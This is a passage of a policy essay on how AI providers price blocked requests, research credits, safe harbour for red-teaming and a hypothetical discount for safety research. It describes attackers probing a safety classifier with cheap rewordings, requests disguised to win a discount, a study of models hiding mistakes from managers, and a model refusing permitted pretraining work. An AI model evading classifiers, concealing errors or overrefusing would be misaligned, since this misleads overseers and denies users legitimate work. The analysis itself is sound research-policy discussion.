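| Fable 5.2 reads the paper | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Opus 5 reads the paper | – | $0.63 | $0.63 |
| Summary | $0.08 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total | $1.08 | $0.68 | $1.68 |

Under the June rules, she would have got a weaker model's answer at that model's lower price, which seems fair. Now the block raises her bill by about 55%, and she still gets the weaker model's answer. If she had known the classifier would block her request, she could have sent it straight to Opus 5 and paid $0.68.

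According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the company also offers a credit after a block, which removes the extra cost of switching the conversation to Opus 5. The API caches text that a model has already processed so that later requests can reuse it cheaply. Each model has its own cache, so a switch means storing the whole conversation again. The credit doesn't refund the charge for the blocked request.

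Suppose the researcher's paper is already in Fable 5.2's cache when a follow-up question triggers the classifier. The blocked request then costs her less than three cents. She would pay about $0.78 to store the paper in Opus 5's cache without the credit, but pays about $0.06 with the credit. In a long conversation, the credit is therefore worth far more than the charge for the blocked request, but it is worth nothing in the first example, where she hadn't cached the paper.

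Anthropic applies the credit automatically if developers use its built-in fallback tools. Developers who write their own have five minutes to claim it and must resend the prompt unchanged. Requests sent in batches get no credit.

The built-in fallback on Anthropic's servers also limits repeated charges by keeping the conversation on Opus 5 for about an hour, so the researcher doesn't pay for a failed attempt with every question. If she returns the next day, Fable 5.2 may read the paper again, and she may pay for another block.

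The distillation classifier can be more expensive for an honest customer, because Anthropic recommends no fallback model for the requests it blocks. Even a field called "reasoning" in the requested output can trigger it. If a developer puts such a field in a template, runs 1,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each through it overnight, and the classifier blocks them all, she pays $40 and gets no answers. Her software may not alert her, because the API reports a refusal as a normal response, not an error.

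### What it costs to probe the filter

Anthropic charges for a blocked request by length:

charge = number of blocked requests × tokens per request × price per token

An attacker looking for wording that gets past the classifier can keep each attempt short. The examples below use Fable 5.2's input price and assume that the classifier blocks every request before any output.

| Sender | Blocked requests | Tokens in each | Charge |
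|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with one long paper | 1 | 125,000 | $1 |
| Researcher with 50 long papers | 50 | 125,000 | $50 |
| Attacker testing short rewordings | 10,000 | 500 | $40 |
| Company trying to extract reasoning on a large scale | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | $40,000 |

The researcher with 50 papers pays more than the attacker with 10,000 attempts. Forty dollars is unlikely to stop anyone who seriously wants to build a weapon, and it won't stop an attacker using a stolen account, since the account's owner gets the bill.

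The charge makes more sense against distillation, because paying $40,000 for a million blocked requests could make the attempt unattractive, especially since they would have been free in August. Counting blocked requests towards rate limits may work better than the price against short probes, because it slows them down.

Anthropic could let each account have, say, 100 blocked requests a month without charge. Both researchers in the table would then pay nothing, while the attacker would still pay for 9,900 of the 10,000 attempts. But an attacker who split those attempts evenly across 100 accounts would also pay nothing, and some distillation campaigns have used thousands of accounts.

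Charging for blocked requests also gives Anthropic slightly less financial reason to fix a classifier that blocks too much. When blocked requests were free, the company bore the cost of processing them. Now it collects a dollar for a blocked research paper, and then $0.68 for the answer from Opus 5. This revenue probably isn't why Anthropic charges, since the sums are small and annoyed customers can leave.

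### Different prices for different customers

Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges people different prices for the same thing for reasons other than cost. For example, a cinema might sell cheaper tickets to students. This works only if the cinema can tell who is a student and can stop students from reselling their tickets to non-students. It can do both by checking student cards at the door.

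AI companies can base a price on the customer, the product or the content of the request. Anthropic bases prices on the customer when it negotiates discounts with particular organizations. For this, it has to know who the customer is, but not what each request is for. Most research credits work the same way.

Basing the price on the product requires even less knowledge, because customers sort themselves. Input to Fable 5.2 costs $4 per million tokens for customers who can wait for a batch to finish, $8 at normal speed and $16 in a faster mode. A safety researcher who runs evaluations overnight can get the half-price rate without proving anything. So can a company that analyses its sales calls overnight. (Part of the difference may reflect Anthropic's costs, in which case it isn't price discrimination in the strict sense.)

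Prices can also depend on the request without any judgement of its purpose. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. A customer can count the tokens before sending the prompt and check the bill afterwards, but she can't do the same when the price depends on how a classifier labels her purpose.

No major AI provider is known to set its general prices by inferred purpose. Anthropic's charges for blocked requests come closest, but they apply only when a classifier stops a request, and they depend mostly on the request's topic rather than its purpose. If Fable 5.2 answers both the vaccine researcher and a student with a biology exam, they pay the same price per token.

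Resale already weakens identity checks, and it would also be a problem for any large discount tied to an account. In July, EvoLink's *Claude Fable 5 API Pricing* (2026) advertised the model at 10% below Anthropic's list price. If a researcher could buy Fable 5.2 input for $4 per million tokens instead of $8, she could resell it for $6. She and her buyer would each gain $2, and Anthropic would lose a full-price sale.

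A discount that depended on the content of each request would be harder to resell, since the buyer's requests would have to look like research too. Anthropic would worry less about who was using the account, but it would need a classifier that could recognize research. An ineligible customer could then try to disguise her own requests as research instead of buying someone else's access.

Since October, Anthropic has let companies that resell its API identify the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict one of those customers without cutting off the whole company. This helps with resellers who cooperate, but a researcher who was secretly reselling her discounted access would be unlikely to identify her buyers.

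### When the bill depends on the program

Anthropic has already charged customers differently for the same model depending on which program sent the request. Its subscriptions include some usage for a fixed monthly fee, which can be much cheaper than paying per token. From 4 April 2026, subscribers could no longer use this allowance with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that works with Claude. *Third-Party Billing Wall, Coefficient Bio & Two API Deadlines* (2026) reports that they had to pay separately for OpenClaw usage, and that Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all third-party harnesses, programs for running a model as an agent.

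Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said the company had not built its subscriptions for the way people use programs such as OpenClaw. The argument is reasonable on cost, since an agent can work all day while a person typing questions eventually stops. But a subscriber lost the cheaper rate even for running OpenClaw for ten minutes, while one who kept Claude Code busy within the plan's limits still got it.

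The rule was still in place in July, when a developer tried to use a Claude subscription with another program, Pi. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduces the resulting warning that such use was "billed per token". In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some subscriptions, which may offset part of the cost for people who prefer other programs.

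To enforce such a rule, Anthropic has to recognize which program is sending a request, and it has made mistakes. The software company MindStudio describes one, known as the Hermes.md bug, that led to a subscriber being wrongly charged. An Anthropic employee attributed it to the detection of third-party harnesses and to the way the company added "git status" to the model's instructions. This status is a summary of a project's current state produced by Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The detector apparently mistook something in the summary for a sign that the subscriber was using another company's program.

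Theo Brown reported that Claude Code would either refuse to work or charge extra if a recently saved change to a project contained the word OpenClaw in a piece of data. A programmer could presumably have triggered this by writing about OpenClaw without running it.

Anthropic's support staff first told the affected subscriber that they could not compensate users for incorrect billing. Their reply drew 1.4 million views after it appeared on Reddit, and Brown's post drew another million. Anthropic then fixed the bug and promised affected users a refund and another month's worth of credit.

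A wrong bill is easier to correct than a wrong refusal, because a refund restores the money, while an answer that arrives a week late may be useless. But someone first has to notice the charge and find its cause. A user overcharged by a few dollars might never have looked into it if the story hadn't spread.

The detector can also make the opposite mistake and give the cheaper rate to a subscriber who disguises OpenClaw as Claude Code. Invidious Musings mentions open-source projects that try to get around the restriction, so some subscribers evidently want to. Anthropic can make the detector stricter, but it then risks charging the higher rate to more subscribers who really are using Claude Code.

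## Free and discounted access for researchers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let some researchers use their models free or at a reduced price. Researchers have to apply, and for most programmes the company judges the project as well as the person. Once approved, they can spend their credits much like money. The published terms don't mention checking individual requests against the proposal, so the company doesn't need a classifier to recognize research. If someone gets $1,000 in credits with a false proposal, the company loses at most $1,000.

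Besides money, many researchers ask for permission to test unsafe behaviour without losing their accounts, deeper technical access than ordinary customers get, or a chance to examine a model before its release. The application programmes offer very little of this.

### Programmes in late 2026

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program supports work on the responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists topics including alignment (making a model's aims match what people want), fairness, misuse and economics. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company checks whether a proposal fits its priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. It especially wants to help researchers with limited resources, but applicants must belong to a research organization or a nonprofit that does research, which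 excludes independent researchers, who may have the least money.

Anthropic has separate programmes for AI safety and for science. Its External Researcher Access Program usually gives safety researchers $1,000 in credits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine developers. AI for Science was mostly for biologists until August, when Anthropic opened it to more fields and offered up to $50,000 per project. An older help page gives a limit of $20,000 over six months. Anthropic also set aside 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists. Only the head of a research group can register for these, so a doctoral student needs her supervisor to register.

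Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes the Gemini Academic Program, which is open to all sciences, though Google is particularly interested in topics such as evaluating models. In 2024, Google also offered PhD students up to $1,000 in credits for its cloud computing service.

| Programme | Who can apply | Support | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic or other research organizations, and nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months | Review every three months; credits arrive about four to six weeks later |
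| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | Usually $1,000 in API credits, occasionally more | Application; Anthropic supports topics it considers high priority |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project | Monthly review of merit, impact, feasibility and biosecurity |
| Anthropic team plan for scientists | Heads of research groups at academic or nonprofit institutions | One year of free standard subscriptions, or larger ones at $15 a month | Verification of the applicant |
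| Google Gemini Academic Program | Academic faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries | API credits and higher rate limits; no published amount | Monthly review; Google can withdraw credits at its discretion |

Some conditions are unrelated to the research. The rules of Anthropic's AI for Science program exclude legal residents of China, Russia and several other countries. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews and allow Anthropic to use their names and photographs in advertising.

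The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, based on evidence up to early June 2026.

Larger sums come from funds that several organizations share. In February, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for studying how large groups of AI agents behave. Google DeepMind's partners included ARIA, a British public funding agency. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the call had two tiers of awards, one of up to $300,000 and one of up to $1 million. The call closed in August.

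### What $1,000 buys

Take the student who wants to place a model in 1,000 simulated offices and count how often it hides a mistake from its manager. Suppose each office takes 30 steps. At every step, the model reads the whole conversation so far, which averages 20,000 tokens, and writes another 500. At Fable 5.2's prices, one office costs:

600,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 15,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $4.80 + $0.60 = $5.40

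Most of the input repeats from step to step, so with good use of caching, the cost might fall to about $1.10.

With one set of 1,000 offices, she can measure how often the model hides mistakes. To find out whether it hides more of them when the manager is angry or a deadline is close, she has to compare several versions of the scenario.

| Experiment | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
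| One office | $5.40 | about $1.10 |
| 1,000 offices | $5,400 | about $1,100 |
| 1,000 offices in each of six versions | $32,400 | about $6,600 |

Even with caching, a $1,000 grant would not quite pay for the 1,000 offices and would cover about 15% of the comparison. She would also have to pay for failed trial runs and probably for a second model to grade the results. A cheaper model or shorter scenarios would lower the cost, but she might then learn less about the best models.

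The same grant suits studies of single answers better than studies of agents, which make many requests for each result. Sending 10,000 questions to Fable 5.2 costs $160 if each question has 500 tokens and each answer has 300. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute already listed $1,000 as the usual grant at Anthropic and the maximum at OpenAI.

A physicist can apply to Anthropic for 50 times what a safety researcher usually gets. The student could apply to AI for Science herself, since its help page lists computer science as a supported field, but she would be competing with projects on rare diseases and new materials.

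She may also have to wait. If she misses OpenAI's September review, the next one is in December, and the credits would arrive in January or February. Models can change faster than that. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks apart.

### Who receives credits, and what they achieve

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish approval rates or full lists of recipients for their credit programmes. There also seems to be no study of whether the credits led to more research. A list of papers by recipients wouldn't show this, because some recipients would have done the same work with other funding.

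The closest evidence on outcomes comes from Anthropic's Fellows Program, which provides four months of funding and mentoring. Anthropic says that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. Because fellows receive this support and Anthropic selects people it considers promising, their success is weak evidence about what $1,000 in credits does for someone working alone.

Anthropic could find out more at little expense by comparing the later work of applicants who narrowly won credits with that of applicants who narrowly missed them. Under the AI for Science rules, credits go to the highest-scoring eligible applications, so these two groups should otherwise be much alike. The compulsory surveys would supply some of the data, but Anthropic would also have to ask the unsuccessful applicants.

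In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) say that companies may favour researchers who share their values when choosing whom to give access. They call access programmes an inadequate substitute for independent access because the programmes reach too few communities, have too little money and depend on the companies. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, adds that some programmes did not respond to applicants.

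Such favouritism would be hard to detect. A researcher who needs more OpenAI credits has to submit a new application and describe her progress, which gives her a reason not to embarrass the company. Anthropic doesn't send individual replies to unsuccessful AI for Science applicants, so a critic who is rejected can't tell whether the reason was the quality of the project or its criticism of the company. None of this shows that either company turns critics away.

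### Credits without permission

Some safety research requires red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. On its help page for AI for Science, Anthropic calls this work crucial in answer to researchers who want to do it without having their accounts flagged, but it doesn't exempt them from its usage policy. It takes its usual action if an account's prompts break the rules too often. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that standard usage policies also applied to Anthropic's credits for safety research and to OpenAI's programme.

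OpenAI invites proposals to study how people could misuse its systems, but it may suspend a researcher who tries out the misuse she is studying. She can appeal if she thinks the suspension is a mistake.

Credits don't exempt researchers from the classifiers either. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists in August, it said biologists and chemists would still have to use Opus models. Anthropic now charges for blocked biology requests, so a recipient who tries Fable anyway presumably spends part of her grant on refusals.

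### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour to people who test their models in good faith. The companies would promise in advance to protect these testers from lawsuits (the legal part) and account suspension (the technical part). The idea comes from computer security. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That policy may not cover AI research unrelated to security, such as testing whether a chatbot flatters its users.

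More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

Criminals might claim to be researchers once a company caught them. Suppose a company is about to suspend 1,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to honest testers. If saying "I was doing research" were enough to keep an account, the other 980 users would say it too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore rejects blanket immunity and would have researchers show that they met set conditions, which someone could check later in a dispute. A tester could produce a dated plan, records of her tests and the report she sent to the company. A criminal could fake these, but would have to prepare them before being caught.

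Checking afterwards doesn't help if the model has already given someone dangerous instructions. But a company can offer a safe harbour, promising not to punish the tester, while its classifiers still block her requests. That is enough if she only wants to know whether the blocks work. To study the dangerous answers themselves, she needs something closer to the verified access that some security professionals have.

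In January 2026, HackerOne, which connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their systems, published a standard text for such promises, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from any of its terms that would interfere, and agrees not to sue researchers even for getting around its technical protections. Researchers must design their tests to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to make the system safer. The protection may not cover demanding payment before revealing a flaw or copying a model to build a competitor. The statement doesn't mention account suspensions, though exempting research from the terms should remove the usual reason for them.

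Any promise to researchers acting in good faith depends on who decides what good faith means. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this in their security research policies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A company needs to act quickly against an attack, but if it also makes the final decision, a researcher has little protection when she most needs it, after finding something that makes the company look bad. An outside reviewer could hear her appeal without delaying the company's first response.

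AI companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. Stanford HAI reports that none of the seven developers in the 2024 study offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft. Cohere allowed people to stress-test its models if they disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop describes it, covers searching for security vulnerabilities and asks researchers to coordinate with the company before publishing. In its report on the HackerOne text, CyberScoop names no AI developer that had adopted it.

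Professional evaluators can negotiate their own protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside a developer, suggests that their contract include a safe harbour that ends if they go beyond the agreed tests. It notes that this makes agreements more complex and expensive. An evaluation organization may be able to afford that, but the student with her simulated offices probably can't.

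### Access to the model's internals

If the student studies how a model stores facts, she needs more than credits and a safe harbour. She has to see the model's activations, and perhaps retrain it to see what changes, but an ordinary API mostly gives her the generated text.

Researchers have asked for more than this for years. In a 2023 study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what outside researchers need and recommended a research API that would let them, among other things, see the probabilities behind a model's choice of words, modify the model and compare related models. A 2024 review commissioned by Mozilla also examined access to closed models and how to improve it.

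Since then, money has become easier to get, at least in the natural sciences, but the leading American companies still grant deep access mainly by arrangement. Anthropic's science programme excludes non-public models, which the company reserves for "a very limited number" of partners who test models before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reserves deep access for trusted outside assessments. There are exceptions for individuals. Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, the same access as an employee.

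Anyone can now download capable models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Researchers can inspect and retrain these models without applying for access, and no company can suspend them. DeepSeek also publishes copies saved during training, which would let researchers follow how a model learns a fact. Some of the developers that give safety researchers the deepest access also have the worst safety grades. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety overall, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud only slightly better ones.

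Open release is a risky way to support research because criminals get the same access as researchers and can strip out a model's safeguards. Researchers also have to find their own computers to run the model. What they learn about a DeepSeek model may not hold for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are more capable and were trained differently.

### Early access and the UK AI Security Institute

A test can influence a model's release only if it happens beforehand. Developers usually give early access to a few organizations they choose. One is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading companies' models since 2023. It has expert staff and more money than any other government body of its kind, but companies share their models with it voluntarily.

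In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this had never happened before. Anthropic said at the time that only a set of US organizations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

Later that month, news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. This is a serious reason when a model is good at finding software flaws, though Britain has systems to protect too. The news came two days after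 the companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The White House soon reversed its position. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. It came too late for the institute to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

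The institute lost its access through no fault of its own and needed a minister's help to get it back. Narayan said he was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

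## A proposed discount for safety research, decided by a classifier

Safety researchers who want free or cheaper access to a commercial model have to apply for it, and some wait months. A classifier could remove the need to apply by recognizing safety research from the requests and lowering the price immediately. The student with her simulated offices would not have to fill in a form or meet a deadline. An independent researcher, whom OpenAI's credit programme excludes, would pay the same price as a professor.

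### What people have proposed

Nobody appears to have published a plan for such a discount, but several proposals contain parts of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that governments could subsidize computing power for technologies that reduce risk, so that these arrive before more dangerous ones. One of its examples is cheap use of AI models for cyberdefence. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends giving people who work on cyberdefence priority access to public research facilities.

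Other proposals are directed at AI companies. *AI labs can boost external safety research* asks them to give outside safety researchers API credits and deeper technical access. *Model access for third parties*, written in mid-2026, argues that safety groups outside the companies should get the best internal models at no markup. It argues that charitable funders could probably cover the cost, and that if they can't, the groups should lobby companies or governments for subsidies. *LLMs for Alignment Research* proposes that companies make their public models more useful for safety research than for capability research, which would change what the models can do rather than their price.

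The nearest design, which mhdempsey proposes in *Risk Tokens*, also uses a classifier to set the price of each request, but it adds a surcharge for dangerous subjects instead of giving a discount for safety research. A question about protein folding would cost the normal rate, while questions about making toxins would cost exponentially more. Legitimate researchers would pay the surcharge too, so mhdempsey suggests allowances and grants for institutions and individuals. Someone would still have to choose who receives them, because the classifier only detects danger.

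A discount decided by a classifier is therefore a hypothetical design. In its simplest form, the provider halves the price of every request that the classifier labels as safety research, without checking who sent it. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. Safety research benefits people other than those who pay for it, so it gets too little money.
2. Cheaper access to models would lead to more of it.
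3. A classifier can recognize it.
4. The additional research is worth more than the discounts that go to other work.

### Whether safety research gets too little money

If one developer finds a way to stop models from hiding their mistakes and publishes it, every other developer can use it, so each developer has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the research. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes safety research as a public good with this problem, and proposes that the government add to what developers contribute.

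But providers can also profit from safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose business customers bear costs when its AI model behaves unsafely. The provider can charge them more for a safer model, so it has a reason to invest in safety, and competition among the customers generally increases that investment. This result depends on an assumption that may fail in fast-changing industries such as AI.

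The first premise is therefore truer of some safety research than of the rest. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot will pay to stop it from inventing refund policies, but it has much less reason to pay for a study of how often all the leading models deceive their users. A discount for everything called safety research would subsidize both kinds of work.

Nobody knows how much computing power or money would be enough for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, mentions OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to the alignment of superintelligent AI, and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Even if the total is far too low, some safety groups may have plenty of money. *Model access for third parties* predicts that outside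 groups will be able to spend billions of dollars on making advanced AI go well, though the student is unlikely to receive much of that.

### Whether a lower price leads to more research

The student has a budget of $4,000, so she could afford her $6,600 comparison of six scenarios only with the 50% discount.

A well-funded group might run the same experiments with or without the discount. Suppose a request costs 20 cents, and safety researchers send 8,000 requests at that price but would send 10,000 at half price. The discount then produces 2,000 more requests and lowers the price of 8,000 that the researchers would have sent anyway. They may still spend the savings on research, such as an assistant's salary. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that more computing power only helps if there are people who can use it well.

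Some researchers are held back by a model's safeguards rather than its price, and cheaper tokens would not fix that. In the comments on *Model access for third parties*, one person reports that Fable refused anything involving pretraining, even for toy models, though another had used about two million tokens on small models without trouble. A commenter from METR, which evaluates AI models, writes that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models do AI research.

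### A model of subsidies in a safety race

For companies that build AI, an economic model offers some evidence on the second premise. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how the price of computing power affects safety when developers race to build a powerful system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning but can make the system harder to keep safe. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone bears a cost. The two main equations are:

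performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

Here, safety is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. A and B describe how productive the developer is, α and β describe how much more computing power helps, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a price cut leads a developer to buy four times as much computing power for each purpose. Performance then doubles, and the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 41% if θ is 0.5 but fall by half if θ is 2. In general, when all developers in the model are identical, cheaper computing power increases safety only if θ is less than α/β.

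Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidizing one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even when it goes to the more cautious developer, because rivals cut corners to keep up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the cautious developer is reliably better than subsidizing its rival only when the rival believes safety is far easier to achieve.

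These results come from solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, so they are not general proofs. The model assumes that computing power is the only thing developers buy, that they all choose once, at the same time, and that whoever sets the prices knows how productive each developer is and what it believes.

None of this tests a classifier. The subsidy in the model lowers the price of all the computing power a developer buys, including what it uses for performance. The model has no false positives, and nobody in it can get the subsidy by pretending to be someone else. It also leaves out academics and nonprofits, who are not trying to win the race and would be the obvious recipients of a research discount.

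A follow-up by the same team, quevivasbien's *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, comes closer. It compares subsidies that developers can use only for safety research with subsidies for developers who can certify that they will reach a required level of safety. Both work better than an unrestricted subsidy, and certification can work much better than the restriction to safety research. One likely reason is that developers can shift their own money to other uses. If a developer would have spent $1 million on safety requests anyway, a 50% discount frees $500,000 for performance, and even a perfect classifier couldn't prevent that.

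### Whether a classifier can find safety research

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 are safety research, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The discount goes to 9,000 of the safety requests and 19,800 of the 990,000 others, so precision is only 31%. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, only 990 other requests would get the discount, and precision would be 90%.

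A false positive rate this low is possible. The weapons classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built flags an even smaller share of all requests, but the requests it looks for have little in common with most of the others. A classifier for safety research would have to separate safety research from very similar work. If 20,000 of the other requests came from ordinary machine learning research, the classifier could wrongly accept at most 990 of them, about 5%, even if it made no mistakes on the remaining 970,000.

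This boundary is hard to draw even with far more information than a request contains, as Anthropic's limits on building language models show. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies developing the most advanced models spend, for example, 25% of their computing power on safety research or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. It argues that most research will probably mix safety and capability work, so a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. Auditors would instead make sure that companies published the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing power to improve its models' capabilities would then pay the full cost while sharing the benefit with its competitors.

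Recall may be a problem too. The student's 1,000 offices produce 30,000 requests, and in most of them a model is reading email or updating a calendar. She made the offices realistic because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. That realism also makes it harder for the classifier to distinguish her requests from an ordinary customer's office work. She could write "this is a safety evaluation" at the top of every request to get the discount, but that would spoil the experiment.

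The provider could let her put the explanation in a separate field that only the classifier reads, but everyone else could fill in that field too.

### Disguised requests

If the false positive rate is again 2%, but 5% of the other requests are disguised as safety research and the disguise works 80% of the time, then 39,600 of the 49,500 disguised requests get the discount. The classifier also gives it to 2% of the 940,500 undisguised ones, or 18,810. The 9,000 safety requests are now only 13% of those that get the discount.

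| False positive rate for undisguised requests | Disguised share of other requests | Safety requests discounted | Other requests discounted | Precision | Total discount for each $1 that reaches safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | $3.20 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% | $1.11 |
| 2% | 5% | 9,000 | 58,410 | 13% | $7.49 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9,000 | about 40,540 | 18% | $5.50 |

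In the last row, the classifier almost never mislabels an honest request as safety research, but precision is still only 18%. A provider that tested its classifier on traffic from before the discount would measure the 90% precision in the second row, but precision might fall to 18% after the launch.

The 5% and the 80% are invented, but a discount should attract far more disguised requests than a block. With a block, only people whose requests would be stopped have a reason to disguise them, whereas with a discount, all 990,000 other requests would be cheaper if they passed for safety research. A company that spends $1 million a month could save up to $500,000 a month, easily enough to pay an engineer to work on the disguise.

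Disguising a request is also easier when the aim is to get a discount than when it is to get past a block. The customer only has to add text to the request, while an attacker has to hide what he wants to know and may get a less useful answer as a result. For example, a company that summarizes sales calls could tell the model that the task is part of a study of honest summarizing and ask for a one-line truthfulness score at the end. The model would still write the summary, and the company would only have to write the added text once, in a template used for every request.

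Failed attempts cost the company almost nothing, because it only pays the full price, and the bill shows which wordings worked. If a phrase backfired, as in *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, the company could find out in an afternoon and choose other words.

Some of these customers would be sincere. For example, a company that tests its own chatbot for flattery before a product launch could honestly consider this safety research.

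### Publishing the criteria

Honest researchers need to know what qualifies for the discount. If the provider announces that evaluations of deception do, the student and a researcher abroad who has never met anyone at the company can both plan their budgets around it. Without published criteria, the discount would mainly help people who already know which terms the field uses.

The sales-call company can learn from the same announcement what to put in its template. Keeping the criteria secret would not stop it for long, since it can vary the wording over thousands of requests and compare the bills. The student sends too few different requests to learn much that way, so secrecy could put her at a disadvantage against the imitators.

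Publishing the criteria for the discount is less of a problem when they are hard to fake. If the provider requires published safety research, someone posing as a safety researcher still has to publish some. A requirement that the request describe a research question is much easier to fake, because it takes only a sentence. A classifier that reads requests has to rely mostly on what the requests say, so most of its criteria will be of this easier kind.

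### Whether the gain exceeds the leakage

At 20 cents per request, the half-price discount is worth 10 cents. Without disguises and with a false positive rate of 2%, the provider gives up $2,880, of which $900 reaches safety research. If the discount leads researchers to send 2,000 additional requests, each costs the provider $1.44:

cost per additional request = total discount / additional safety requests = $2,880 / 2,000 = $1.44

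With the disguises, the total is $6,741, or about $3.37 per additional request. An additional request may well be worth that much, because a single experiment can change how every company trains its models. But the provider could achieve more with the same money. Giving away 14,400 requests, more than all the safety research in the example, would cost $2,880 at the full price of 20 cents each. Some of the free requests would replace ones that researchers would have paid for, and the provider would have to pay staff to choose the recipients, but it would have $3,861 left to do so.

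When the sales-call company gets an undeserved discount, it gains what the provider loses. AI companies already give a great deal away. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* reports that one startup founder received competing offers of cloud and model credits, in some cases totaling more than $3 million. But providers use such credits to win new customers, while an undeserved research discount goes largely to customers who would have paid in full. If much of the discount went to capability research, it could also do harm by speeding up the work that makes safety research more urgent.

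A company may do better to support safety research by cutting its own capability research than through its prices. Gan models a company that can take extra computing power for safety either from its customers or from its capability research. Customers lose less service under the second option if capability research uses more than about 64% of the company's computing power. Gan reads one leading AI company's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. The calculation relies on many assumptions about the pace and danger of AI progress, and on someone being able to tell which research counts as safety.

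### Other ways to pay for safety research

A provider that wants to support safety research has at least five alternatives to an automatic discount:

| Design | What the provider checks | Easiest way to cheat | Who may miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants by application | The proposal and the applicant, before the work begins | Do something other than the proposed project | People who need access now or write poor proposals |
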